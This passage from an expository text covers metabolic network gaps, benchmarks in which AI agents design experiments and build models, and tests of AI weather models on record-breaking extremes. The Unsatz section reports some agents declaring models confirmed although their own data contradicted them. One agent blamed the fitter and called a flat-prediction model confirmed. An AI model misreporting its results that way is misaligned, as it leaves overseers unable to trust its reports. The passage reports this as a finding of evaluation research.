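Neither the balance test nor the energy test can detect a missing reaction, and a network with no reactions would pass both. Removing a reaction deletes its column of S and leaves the other columns unchanged, so the remaining reactions still balance. Removal is also equivalent to fixing the reaction's flux at zero, which cannot raise the maximum in the energy test.

MEMOTE reports traces of some gaps, such as a substance that the cell can make but never use. But in most collections, between 10% and 30% of reactions can never run, and Lieven and colleagues don't regard that as a sign of poor quality. Other gaps are harder to spot. GPT's networks lacked both the reaction that carries lactate into the cell and the one that processes it there, so there was no unused lactate to reveal the gap. A growth test on lactate would reveal it, but only if someone knew that *E. coli*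 can live on lactate and included it in the test. *Mechanistic models of microbial community metabolism* (2021) notes that such a test isn't available for bacteria that don't grow alone in a laboratory.

Growth data may show that a network has a gap without showing which reaction is missing. Gong and colleagues describe a network for *Streptomyces inusitatus* that wrongly predicted no growth on citrate because it couldn't make the amino acid proline. Adding a reaction that makes proline from ornithine raised the predicted growth rate from zero to 0.831, and so did adding a different reaction that completes a route from another starting substance. To find out which route the bacterium uses, someone would have to intervene, for example by deleting the gene for one of the enzymes and seeing whether the cells still grow without added proline.

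## AI agents that build models from their own experiments

Language-model agents can now choose interventions themselves, such as deleting a gene to see whether cells still grow, and build models from the results. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine language models on 80 simulated systems. The equations are newly generated, so an agent can't recall them from a textbook, but the researchers know the right answer in every case.

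### Buying experiments on a budget

A generator writes each system as a short program in a modelling language, and the agents write their own models in the same language. The 20 kinds of system include chemical reactions, ecosystems, networks, waves and random processes. Each agent is told what it can measure and control, but not the equations or the number of latent states. Systems of nine kinds may have one or two uninformative channels, which carry only noise or an altered copy of a real signal. The instructions warn that such channels may exist but don't identify them.

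One of the ecosystems has two populations that an agent can measure. Each population feeds on its own hidden resource and depletes the resource that the other one needs. The agent has 243 units to spend. A standard run costs 2 units, and a run with different starting populations costs 3. For 6 units the agent can add organisms partway through, for 8 it can hold one population fixed for a while, and for 10 it can change the feed rate (how fast the resources are replenished). A run that can start from a wider range of populations and last up to three times as long costs 14. The most expensive option is an *assay*, which costs 15 and gives the exact value of one latent state at one moment.

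When an agent proposes a model, a program called the fitter looks for the coefficients that minimise the training error on all the runs the agent has obtained. Every agent uses the same fitter, and none can run code of its own. If agents did their own fitting, one with the right model structure might fail because of poor numerical work, and it would be unclear whether the structure or the fitting was at fault. With a shared fitter, Ji and colleagues can also fit the true structure to an agent's data to check whether those data were good enough.

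The last model an agent submits then faces up to three kinds of hidden test. In the ecosystems they are:

- *Conditions outside the ordinary range.* Populations start at three to six times the ordinary maximum, or the feed rate goes above its highest ordinary setting.
- *Interventions.* The tester adds organisms, holds a population fixed or changes the feed rate, sometimes in ways that the agent could not buy.
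- *Long runs.* The simulation lasts ten times as long as a standard run.

For each kind of test, the scorer divides the model's typical error by how much the measured quantities themselves vary. The worst of the three results is the test error, and a model passes if it is below 0.1. (Random processes have similar tests that compare distributions.)

The scorer compares predictions, not formulas, because different formulas can describe the same behaviour. Of the 230 models that passed, only six had the same terms as the true equations, so requiring identical terms would have rejected the other 224.

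Scoring models by their predictions can also pass models whose explanations are wrong. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra narrowly passed on the ecosystem described above, with a test error of 0.091, but its model wrongly has both populations depleting both resources. The model predicts the populations fairly well, but someone using it to decide which population to remove to save a resource could easily choose the wrong one. *EurekaBench* (2026) scores scientific insight separately from predictive accuracy. The strongest agents it tested came close to human scientists on accuracy but scored far lower on insight.

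### Good data, wrong structure

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each. The table compares the top two models with older methods such as symbolic regression and neural networks.

| Kind of system | Systems | Older methods combined | GPT 6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing over time | 36 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
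| Changing over time and space | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Static or causal | 16 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Random processes | 16 | not applicable | 9 | 7 |

The older methods can't choose experiments, so each received up to three sets of data, and the table counts a system as solved if any method succeeded on any set. They kept up with the agents only on systems that don't change over time. One of them was PDE-FIND, which returned the faulty smoke equation described earlier. It has to calculate spatial derivatives from noisy readings at no more than 32 sensors, whereas an agent's model only has to be simulated and compared with those readings.

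The agents failed in 490 of their 720 investigations. In 268 of those failures, the true structure passed the hidden tests when fitted to the data the agent had collected. In another 180, it passed only if the fitter started from the true coefficients. The data were inadequate in just the remaining 42.

Ji and colleagues confirmed this by swapping structures and data between agents for systems that GPT had solved. GPT's structure passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data, while the failing agents' structures passed in only 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT's data.

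In the 180 cases in the middle, the fitter would probably have returned a poor fit for the right structure, and an agent that saw that fit might well have discarded the structure. Ji and colleagues refit 248 failing models with a much larger computing budget, and none of them passed. This is good evidence that the submitted models had the wrong structure, but the refits did not test better models that the agents may have tried and dropped. An agent can reduce the risk of dropping the right structure by giving the fitter a sensible starting guess.

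Checking only the fit to data would have caught about half of the failures. Of the 321 failing models of non-random systems that ran without diverging or omitting a channel, 163 reproduced their own data with a typical error below a tenth of the data's variation.

### A better fit that explodes

DeepSeek v4.1 Flash investigated another of the ecosystems and submitted four models. The last had a training error 76% below the first on the same eight runs, but the test error rose from 0.29 to 126. (The second number probably includes a penalty for simulations that diverge, so its exact size means little.)

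In the first model, the equation for the second population, b, included the term −0.054b³. This term hardly matters while b is small, but it dominates when b is large and pulls the population back down. The final model has a term in b² instead, with a coefficient that depends on the feed rate u:

0.189/u − 0.191

Above a feed rate of about 0.99 the coefficient is negative, so the term still holds the population back. Below that rate it is positive, and large populations grow faster the larger they get. At the lowest feed rate on offer, 0.3, the whole equation becomes

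b′ = −0.427b + 0.441b² = b(0.441b − 0.427)

where b′ is the rate of change of b. The bracket is zero when b = 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97. A population below 0.97 therefore shrinks, and one above it grows. Because the growth rate itself rises with b, the population becomes infinite in a finite time. Solving the equation for a starting population of 1.25 gives a time of about 3.5 units, less than half the length of a standard run.

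None of DeepSeek's runs at low feed rates reached the threshold of 0.97. Below that threshold, the final model predicts a gentle decline, which matches the data. One hidden test started both populations near 7.3, above the threshold of 1.8 for that feed rate, and the model diverged.

DeepSeek could have discovered the problem by experiment. At the lowest feed rate, the model goes to infinity before the end of a standard run from any starting population above about 1.0, and agents could choose starting populations of up to 1.25 without using extra budget. In these ecosystems such a run uses at most 13 units, out of budgets of 144 or more. An overseer could find the problem without new data by simulating the model from a starting population of 1.25. The agents in the benchmark could not run such a simulation, although they could have done the algebra.

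DeepSeek changed the structure of its model without running an experiment that could have shown the change was wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which evaluates agents on experiments in physical simulators, also found that agents mostly don't run a diagnostic experiment when they change a model's structure.

Some of the 76% improvement may have come from a better fit to the system's third channel, which was only a delayed copy of the second population, rather than from a better model of the populations. The final model has three more coefficients than the first, all in the equation for that channel. In all four submitted models, the latent states serve only to reproduce the delayed copy, and none represents a resource.

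### Choosing the model with the lowest training error

In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final model made worse predictions than an earlier one. That count includes small differences, and in most cases the earlier model was already wrong. Only seven investigations went from a pass to a failure.

Training error seems to explain many of these choices. On 44 of the systems, Ji and colleagues found 48 investigations in which the final model and a better earlier one had been fitted to the same data. In 35 of them, the final model had the lower training error. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agents on other tasks also did not consistently pick the best law among their own candidates.

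The benchmark's design encourages this. The fitter always uses every run the agent has bought, so the agent can't set some aside for testing. It could still hold a model's coefficients fixed, buy a new run and check the model's predictions against it. But every fit returns the training error without the agent having to buy another run.

A revision can also improve one kind of prediction and harm another. When xAI's Grok 4.6 changed one term in its model of a mechanical system, the error on long runs fell from 0.18 to 0.16, but the error outside the ordinary range rose from 0.39 to 0.51. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had a passing model of a random process after 31 experiments. It then ran 13 more and refitted the coefficients without changing the model's structure, and the refitted model failed.

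Some agents also declared models valid when their own data contradicted those models. In a system that simulates measurements of a spectrum, Claude, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek all began with programs that ignored the experimental settings, because they had left out the lines connecting those settings to the model. Claude tried a minimal example, found the omission and later passed. Kimi attributed the problem to the fitter, submitted a model that predicts an intensity of 0.034 under all conditions, and then wrote that the model was confirmed, although Kimi's own measurements ranged from 0.031 to 0.197.

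### Right variables, wrong equations

Among the non-random systems that change over time, excluding networks, the agents solved 71% of those without a latent state and 23% of those with at least one. To see how much of this gap came from hiding the states, Ji and colleagues gave four agents 18 of the harder systems again with every latent state recorded. Successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72 attempts. The same four agents had succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts on systems with no latent states, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than the states being hidden.

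Knowing how many latent states exist didn't help much either. An agent can count them by requesting assays until one comes back empty, and the agents did this in 76 of 162 investigations of those 18 systems. Eight of the 69 final models with the right number of latent states passed, compared with 11 of the 93 with the wrong number. Both rates are about 12%, so describing how a hidden resource changes is evidently much harder than detecting it.

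The same gap appears in a network of twelve variables, all of them measured. GPT and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections, including their directions. DeepSeek made the influence of one variable on another proportional to the difference between them. GPT used the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, which levels off at 1, as the true equations do. GPT's test error was 0.094 and DeepSeek's was 0.97.

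The two forms are nearly the same in ordinary runs. There the variables start between −0.2 and 0.2, so the largest starting difference is 0.4, and its hyperbolic tangent is 0.38. In the hidden tests the starting values go up to 1.2 in either direction. A difference of 2.4 then has a hyperbolic tangent of only 0.98, so a proportional influence is more than twice as strong as it should be. (GPT also gave the individual variables nonlinear behaviour of their own, which DeepSeek did not.)

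Finding the right causal connections still helps. Across all the systems, 47% of the final models with the right connections passed, compared with 17% of the others. But an overseer who approved models because their connections were right would have been wrong more than half the time.

The agents also rarely left anything out. Of the 127 final models for systems with uninformative channels, 115 tried to predict at least one of those channels. This can use up latent states and coefficients, of which a model may have at most 16. Ji and colleagues treat this as a failure to decide what not to model, but their scoring rule encourages it. A model fails automatically if it omits a real channel but loses no points for predicting an uninformative one, so an agent that can't tell the two apart is safer modelling both.

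### Reusing a model

Scientists often try a mechanism that worked in one system on the next. Ji and colleagues tested whether this helps AI agents. When two systems shared a mechanism, agents that started the second with a correct model of the first solved it in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the second system lacked the mechanism, a correct model of the first made almost no difference.

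An agent's own model helped only if it was right. Agents that began with their own failed model solved the related system in 1 of 29 cases, compared with 2 of 29 for agents that began with nothing. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer should test a model before passing it to the next project.

### NewtonBench and altered textbook laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) also lets agents run their own experiments, but its hidden laws are altered versions of 12 textbook laws. Gravity, for example, may weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. An agent can therefore start from a law it knows and look for the change, whereas in Unsatz it has to decide what the model contains.

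Changing an exponent in a law makes its units inconsistent, so Zheng and colleagues give the constant in each law new units to make them consistent again. A strict unit check that assumed the usual units for the gravitational constant G would reject the correct form of the altered law of gravity.

NewtonBench scores formulas as well as predictions. An LLM judge decides whether the agent's formula is equivalent to the true one apart from the values of its constants, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. Most of the models that passed in Unsatz would probably have failed this test. The two scores also respond differently to noisy measurements. Even the smallest amount of noise cut GPT-5-mini's formula score by 12 to 16%. More noise reduced it further, while the prediction error stayed roughly the same. As with the pendulum timings, noise probably hid the small differences between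 rival formulas.

GPT-5 did best of the 11 models in the original study, finding the right formula in 75.9% of all tasks and 40.3% of the hardest ones. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer but smaller models, and the best result was 72.1% overall and 16.7% on the hardest tasks. Neither study included GPT 6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the scores don't show what the strongest current models can do.

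Both studies found evidence that agents hold on to a formula for too long. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the stronger models scored slightly lower when they could run code; GPT-5-mini fell from 53.1% to 48.1%. The researchers suspect that these models used code to refine a formula they already had and stopped looking for others, but their evidence is only a correlation. Yu and colleagues examined 243 attempts by a small Gemini model and found that in 15.7% of them it recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. This fell to 9.5% when the model had to record its hypotheses and the evidence against each one.

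### Running the hidden tests in a laboratory

Conditions in Unsatz are easier than in most laboratories. Every run starts afresh, the noise is well behaved, and the budget is always enough to fit the true structure. Agents can also spend budget to learn the exact value of a variable that nobody has identified, which a real experimenter can't do.

The generator also uses the same language as the agents, so they can always write the true model in it. The language may not be able to express the true model of a real system. It can express 362 of the 368 named scientific models that Ji and colleagues tried to write in it, but not the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation for laser-made patterns, because the language has no spatial derivatives above the second. An agent using this language to study those patterns could never find the right equation.

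Outside a benchmark, an overseer doesn't know the true structure, so they can't fit it to an agent's data to find out why a model failed. But testing predictions requires only new measurements, and a laboratory could run all three kinds of hidden test on at least some systems. The table shows how many systems the two leading agents would have solved if the benchmark had left out one kind of test.

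| Tests left out | GPT 6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 38 |
| conditions outside the ordinary range | 58 | 50 |
| interventions | 50 | 38 |
| long runs | 55 | 46 |

Tests outside the ordinary range caught the most faulty models and are often practical. For example, a biologist with two populations of microbes in a flask can start with five times as many cells. If the apparatus or safety rules don't allow such conditions, the overseer can reserve part of the ordinary range for testing before the agent starts work.

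Interventions are also practical in the lab, where the biologist can add cells or hold a population steady by dilution, but they are much harder to carry out on a lake or a patient. Testing models against interventions exposed few faulty ones that the other tests had missed, perhaps because the agents had often used interventions to build their models. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) relies on this kind of test, scoring models by how well they predict the results of interventions that were not used to fit them.

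Long runs are practical only when the system is fast. Running an experiment for ten times its original length takes ten hours if it first lasted an hour, but a decade if it lasted a growing season. A laboratory that skipped the long runs would have accepted seven more of GPT's models and eight more of Claude's, all of which go wrong over time.

A model can also pass held-out tests because the tests are too easy. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes a replay of 31 archived runs in which agents had tried to discover physical laws. One agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where its wrong law and the right one predict similar results. Its law matched every held-out trajectory to within the noise, even though the agent had identified the wrong force.

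## Choosing where to test: severe storms and a hidden peak

A test in a held-out regime can expose a wrong model only if the tester picks conditions where the model fails. *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (Morales-Alvarado, 2025) gives a simple example. An electron and its antiparticle can collide and turn into a pair of muons. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of muons that leave at an angle θ to the beam is proportional to 1 + c², where c is the cosine of θ. The value of c is 0 at right angles to the beam and 1 or −1 along it.

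Morales-Alvarado simulated such collisions and gave the results to two programs, PySR, which uses an evolutionary search, and LLM-SR, which had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose the formulas. Both found the right form when they had data from all angles. With data only from the middle of the range, around c = 0, they returned very different formulas that fit about equally well there.

| Source | Formula | c = 0.3 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
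|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to all angles | 0.0349 + 0.0343c² | 0.0380 | 0.0627 | 0.0692 |
| LLM-SR, middle only | 0.0347 + 0.0398c² | 0.0383 | 0.0669 | 0.0745 |
| PySR, middle only | 0.0340/(0.9779 − c² − 0.00053/c) | 0.0384 | 0.203 | −1.50 |

LLM-SR found the right form, although its coefficient for c² is about 16% too large. PySR's formula is more than three times too high at c = 0.9, and at c = 1 it predicts a negative number of muons. It also goes to infinity at about c = 0.0005, in the middle of the training data, but that spike is far too narrow to show up in binned data.

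Morales-Alvarado attributes the difference to prior knowledge, because the prompt told GPT-4o that the data were an angular distribution. But GPT-4o may simply have recalled this law from textbooks, which would not help with an unknown law.

Choosing the held-out regime was easy here because there is only one input, and its range has two ends. Atmospheric conditions can differ from the training data in many more ways.

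### Removing the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

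The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues used this to make five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015:

- *Full* contains everything.
- *noTC* leaves out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removes a quarter of the data and roughly all the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5.
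- *Rand* leaves out a random quarter of the data but keeps all the strong cyclones.
- *noWP* and *noNA* leave out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights, and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that count as Category 5 in ERA5 (below 970 hPa). Each network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions.

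The Full and Rand networks forecast these storms fairly well, though they usually predicted somewhat too little strength. Since Rand did about as well as Full, having less data can't explain noTC's worse forecasts. For example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023, and almost all of the Full and Rand forecasts reached Category 5. Every noTC forecast had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure then stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm. When a forecast began after a storm was already stronger than any in its training set, noTC predicted that the storm would weaken.

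The usual scores don't reveal this failure. The noTC networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the strong cyclones about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare.

A check for physical consistency wouldn't have revealed it either. In a real cyclone, the force towards the low-pressure centre nearly balances the outward forces from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts from both Full and noTC broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The difference between them was within the uncertainty, even though Full forecast the storms far better.

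The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than noTC. They predicted that every storm tested would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, noWP was about as good as Full. So FourCastNet can apply some of what it learns about strong cyclones in one ocean to another.

It could not do the same with storms from outside the tropics. The noTC training set still contained plenty of these with pressures below 988 hPa, but no tropical cyclones with pressures that low. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that moist air releases as it rises. A tester therefore can't tell whether a regime is new to a model by looking at the range of a single variable.

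Sun and colleagues tested only one network and one kind of extreme. They expect similar failures in other AI weather models because those models learn in much the same way, but they haven't shown it.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for heavy rain in Texas. The researchers withheld 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave their program, StormGen, the initial rainfall of each withheld storm, and it generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity.

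However, Tsao and colleagues had also instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm. StormGen can supply scenarios for testing flood defences, which is its purpose, but the experiment doesn't show that it could predict which storms will become extreme.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

AI weather models are now very good on average. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with HRES, the leading European physics-based model, on weather from 2020. Two of the three forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three forecast wind better.

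The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues looked only at record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if something capped their forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

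Two later studies argue that this comparison was unfair. An AI model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the local record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 38 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The best forecast of the average is 38 °C, although the record has a 16% chance of being broken. If the temperature reaches 41 °C, this forecast is 3 °C too low, and if it reaches 43 °C, 5 °C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast of the average is correct.

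Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting cases by outcome can mislead, so they also compared cases where both forecasts had predicted a record. HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for heat in *Beyond the record*, and the result depended on the reference data. The AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against the European centre's own analyses.

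*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores the information in each forecast instead of its raw value. By that measure, the AI models are not noticeably worse at extremes than at ordinary weather.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two such models with the European physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), which penalizes both missed records and false alarms. For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, and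 the other AI model, WeatherGen, scored 21% better.

Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, but its Brier score was still clearly worse than the AI models' scores.

ERA5 and the European centre's analyses often disagree about which events were records. ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases of record heat in 2022 and the centre's analyses contain about 796,000, but only 317,000 cases appear in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost much of their advantage. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was ahead by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

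Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at more extreme heat, at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the physics-based one on a measure that covers the probability and severity of such heat. Most of this gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. It occurred in only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at one time, and in those cases WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The AI advantage was less consistent for wind.

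The ranking of these models also changed depending on which data the tester treated as the truth and whether false alarms counted. A tester therefore has to make these choices as well as choose the conditions.

The good results for record heat don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A temperature that would break London's record is ordinary in Baghdad. The noTC training set, by contrast, had no strong cyclones anywhere in the tropics. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

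AI models trained on strong cyclones now forecast them well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the European ensemble, though the strongest winds it predicted were still too weak. According to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm paths in the 2025 hurricane season were off by about 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the DeepMind model also beat the official US intensity forecasts at most lead times.

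Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica that season with winds of 185 mph. WUSF (2025) reports that the DeepMind model correctly predicted the storm's path and its Category 5 strength. The model's training data presumably included earlier Category 5 storms, so Melissa required less extrapolation from it than Lee did from noTC.

### A peak that two agents missed

Sun and colleagues could choose a useful regime to test because they already knew that strong cyclones exist. In a new system, researchers may not know which regime holds a surprise. Researchers also fixed the hidden tests in Unsatz beforehand, but an agent that plans its own experiments decides where to look.

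Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, tested how well two agents do this, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each had to find an equation for a quantity y that depends on three inputs. y rises with the first input, x₁, and then levels off. As x₂ goes from 0 to 10, y falls smoothly, except for a narrow peak that covers 7% of the range. The third input has no effect. At x₁ = 40, the peak raises y by up to 31 times the measurement noise, so it would be hard to miss in a measurement near its centre.

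Each agent had 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time. Both agents started with the same four measurements, all outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, an agent proposed up to three equations, chose two new conditions to measure, and received two readings for each condition. The agents knew the range of each input and the size of the noise, but had no hint that there might be a peak.

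| Method | Trials with a measurement inside the peak | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |
| Random sampling | 82% expected | not applicable |
| Halving the widest gap in x₂ | 32 of 32 | not applicable |

A random value of x₂ has a 7% chance of landing inside the peak, so the chance that all 24 measurements miss is 0.93²⁴, or about 18%. Random sampling therefore has about an 82% chance of placing at least one measurement inside the peak, compared with 59% for Sonnet and 3% for GPT.

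### Why disagreement leads away from the peak

A common way to choose the next experiment is to measure where the leading models disagree most. This makes sense if one of those models is roughly right, because the measurement will rule out some of the others. It doesn't work if all the models leave out the same thing.

The agents saw their equations ranked by BIC, one of the two scores applied earlier to the equations for laser-made patterns. With a known noise level, its formula is

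BIC = χ² + k ln N

Here χ² is the sum of the squared errors in units of the noise, k is the number of coefficients and N is the number of readings. A peak needs three extra coefficients, for its height, position and width. If no reading falls inside the peak, these coefficients can't reduce χ² much, but they add 3 ln N to the score. A trial ends with 56 readings, so the penalty reaches about 12. Smooth curves therefore stay at the top of the ranking.

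None of the leading curves has a peak, so they agree closely in the gap where the real peak is. They differ mostly near x₂ = 0, where they are steepest and a small change in a coefficient has the largest effect. Before the first measurement inside the peak, the curves disagreed most at x₂ of 1 or less in 78% of Sonnet's rounds and 64% of GPT's. The point of greatest disagreement was inside the peak in only 0.8% and 2.0% of rounds, respectively. Measuring near zero then produces slightly better smooth curves, which again agree in the gap.

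GPT's choice of conditions tracked the disagreement among its top equations much more closely than Sonnet's did. At the conditions GPT chose, its top equations typically differed by 92% of the largest difference at any available condition, compared with 48% for Sonnet. But even that largest difference was usually smaller than the noise in a single reading. GPT took 70% of its measurements at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2 to distinguish curves that were nearly the same.

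Sonnet spread its measurements more widely but had a different weakness, a tendency to measure at whole numbers. It measured inside 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between two whole numbers. An overseer could easily notice this by plotting where the agent had measured.

One measurement inside the peak was rarely enough. In one trial, Sonnet measured near the edge of a peak in round 5, where y was above the smooth curve by 1.6 times the noise. Two such readings add about 5 to χ², less than the penalty of about 10 at that stage, so the smooth curve still scored best. In round 9, Sonnet measured the same peak where y was above the curve by 15.7 times the noise, and two such readings add nearly 500. It then proposed a peak, measured several points across it and found the equation.

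The penalty doesn't explain every failure after a weak measurement. By the same arithmetic, two readings at about 2.5 times the noise should justify a peak. Yet in 11 of the 13 trials where the signal stayed below 10 times the noise, the top equation never included a peak. Either the smooth curves could bend enough to fit the readings, or Sonnet didn't propose a suitable peak.

Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet to study what happens after an agent takes a measurement inside the peak. Across all 64 trials, Sonnet measured inside the peak in 32 and solved 11 of those. It solved all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions there, one of the five with two positions, and none of the 17 with one. It makes sense that three positions would be enough, since the peak's shape has three unknown numbers. But an agent that already suspects a peak is more likely to take more measurements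 there, so the extra measurements may not fully explain the higher success rate.

Random sampling wouldn't have been enough to solve most trials either. It would place three or more of its 24 measurements inside the peak only about 23% of the time, close to the 22% of trials that Sonnet solved. Cang recommends spreading the early measurements across the widest gaps and then concentrating on anything unusual. Fourteen evenly spaced values of x₂ would be certain to hit a peak of this width, leaving ten measurements to work out its shape.

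Every trial contained a peak, so the experiment doesn't show how much this strategy would hurt the results when there is no peak. If the curve were smooth, some of those 14 measurements would have been more useful where the models disagree.

### Filling gaps with more variables

Halving the widest gap worked in every trial partly because the method was given the input to search. The peak also extends across the whole range of x₃ and nearly all of x₁, so a measurement only needs the right value of x₂ to detect the peak. A feature that appears only when several inputs have the right values at once is much harder to find. The table assumes each of those inputs must be within a particular 7% of its range.

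| Inputs that must be right | Share of all conditions | Chance that 24 random measurements hit it | Grid points needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 82% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 11% | 196 |
| 3 | 0.034% | 0.8% | 2,744 |

If the feature depends on only one input but nobody knows which, a *Latin hypercube* is a good choice. It divides each input's range into as many slices as there are measurements and places exactly one measurement in each slice. With 24 measurements, at least one would land in a band covering 7% of any single input's range at least 97% of the time. The same odds don't apply if the feature appears only when two or three inputs are each in the right range.

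Domain structure can narrow the search. Dimensional analysis reduced the unknown part of the law of gravitation from three variables to one, which is easy to cover with measurements. Experts may also know where to expect sudden changes, such as near a boiling point or a resonance. An agent could get this information from its prompt, as GPT-4o did in the particle-physics study.

An overseer can also take random measurements after the agent has finished. Fifty of them would have a 97% chance of hitting Cang's peak at least once, and the peak is so tall that one good hit would probably expose the error. This works less well for cyclones, which Chalumeau and colleagues say cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Random tests of a weather model would include few strong cyclones, and averaging over all the tests would hide the errors in those few.

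### When nobody can measure the regime

Sometimes the conditions that matter most haven't happened yet, or would be too dangerous to create. One option, which Sun and colleagues used, is to remove the most extreme data available, retrain the model and see whether it can predict them. If it fails, there is little reason to trust it in more extreme conditions. Success is encouraging but not proof, because new effects may appear in those conditions. The test can also take a lot of computation. Training one FourCastNet network took about a week on four processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days, and Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models need much more computation to train.

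If a region has no record of severe cyclones, another option is to use test cases from a different ocean. The FourCastNet results suggest that these cases need to involve the same mechanism, not just similarly extreme values, so winter storms would be a poor substitute.

A simulation can produce conditions that have never occurred. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Forecasters could test other models on such storms, but the results would depend on whether the simulation is right about them. Sun and colleagues prefer physics-based simulations, since nobody has shown that a generative AI model can produce realistic storms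 beyond its training data.

Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI forecasts in parallel. Forecasters could then look more closely when the two differ widely. The second model should rest on different assumptions, because models can agree only because they share a gap, as the smooth curves did. Zhang and colleagues found that the three AI weather models tended to err on the same events, so a second AI model trained on the same data would be a weaker safeguard than a physics-based one.

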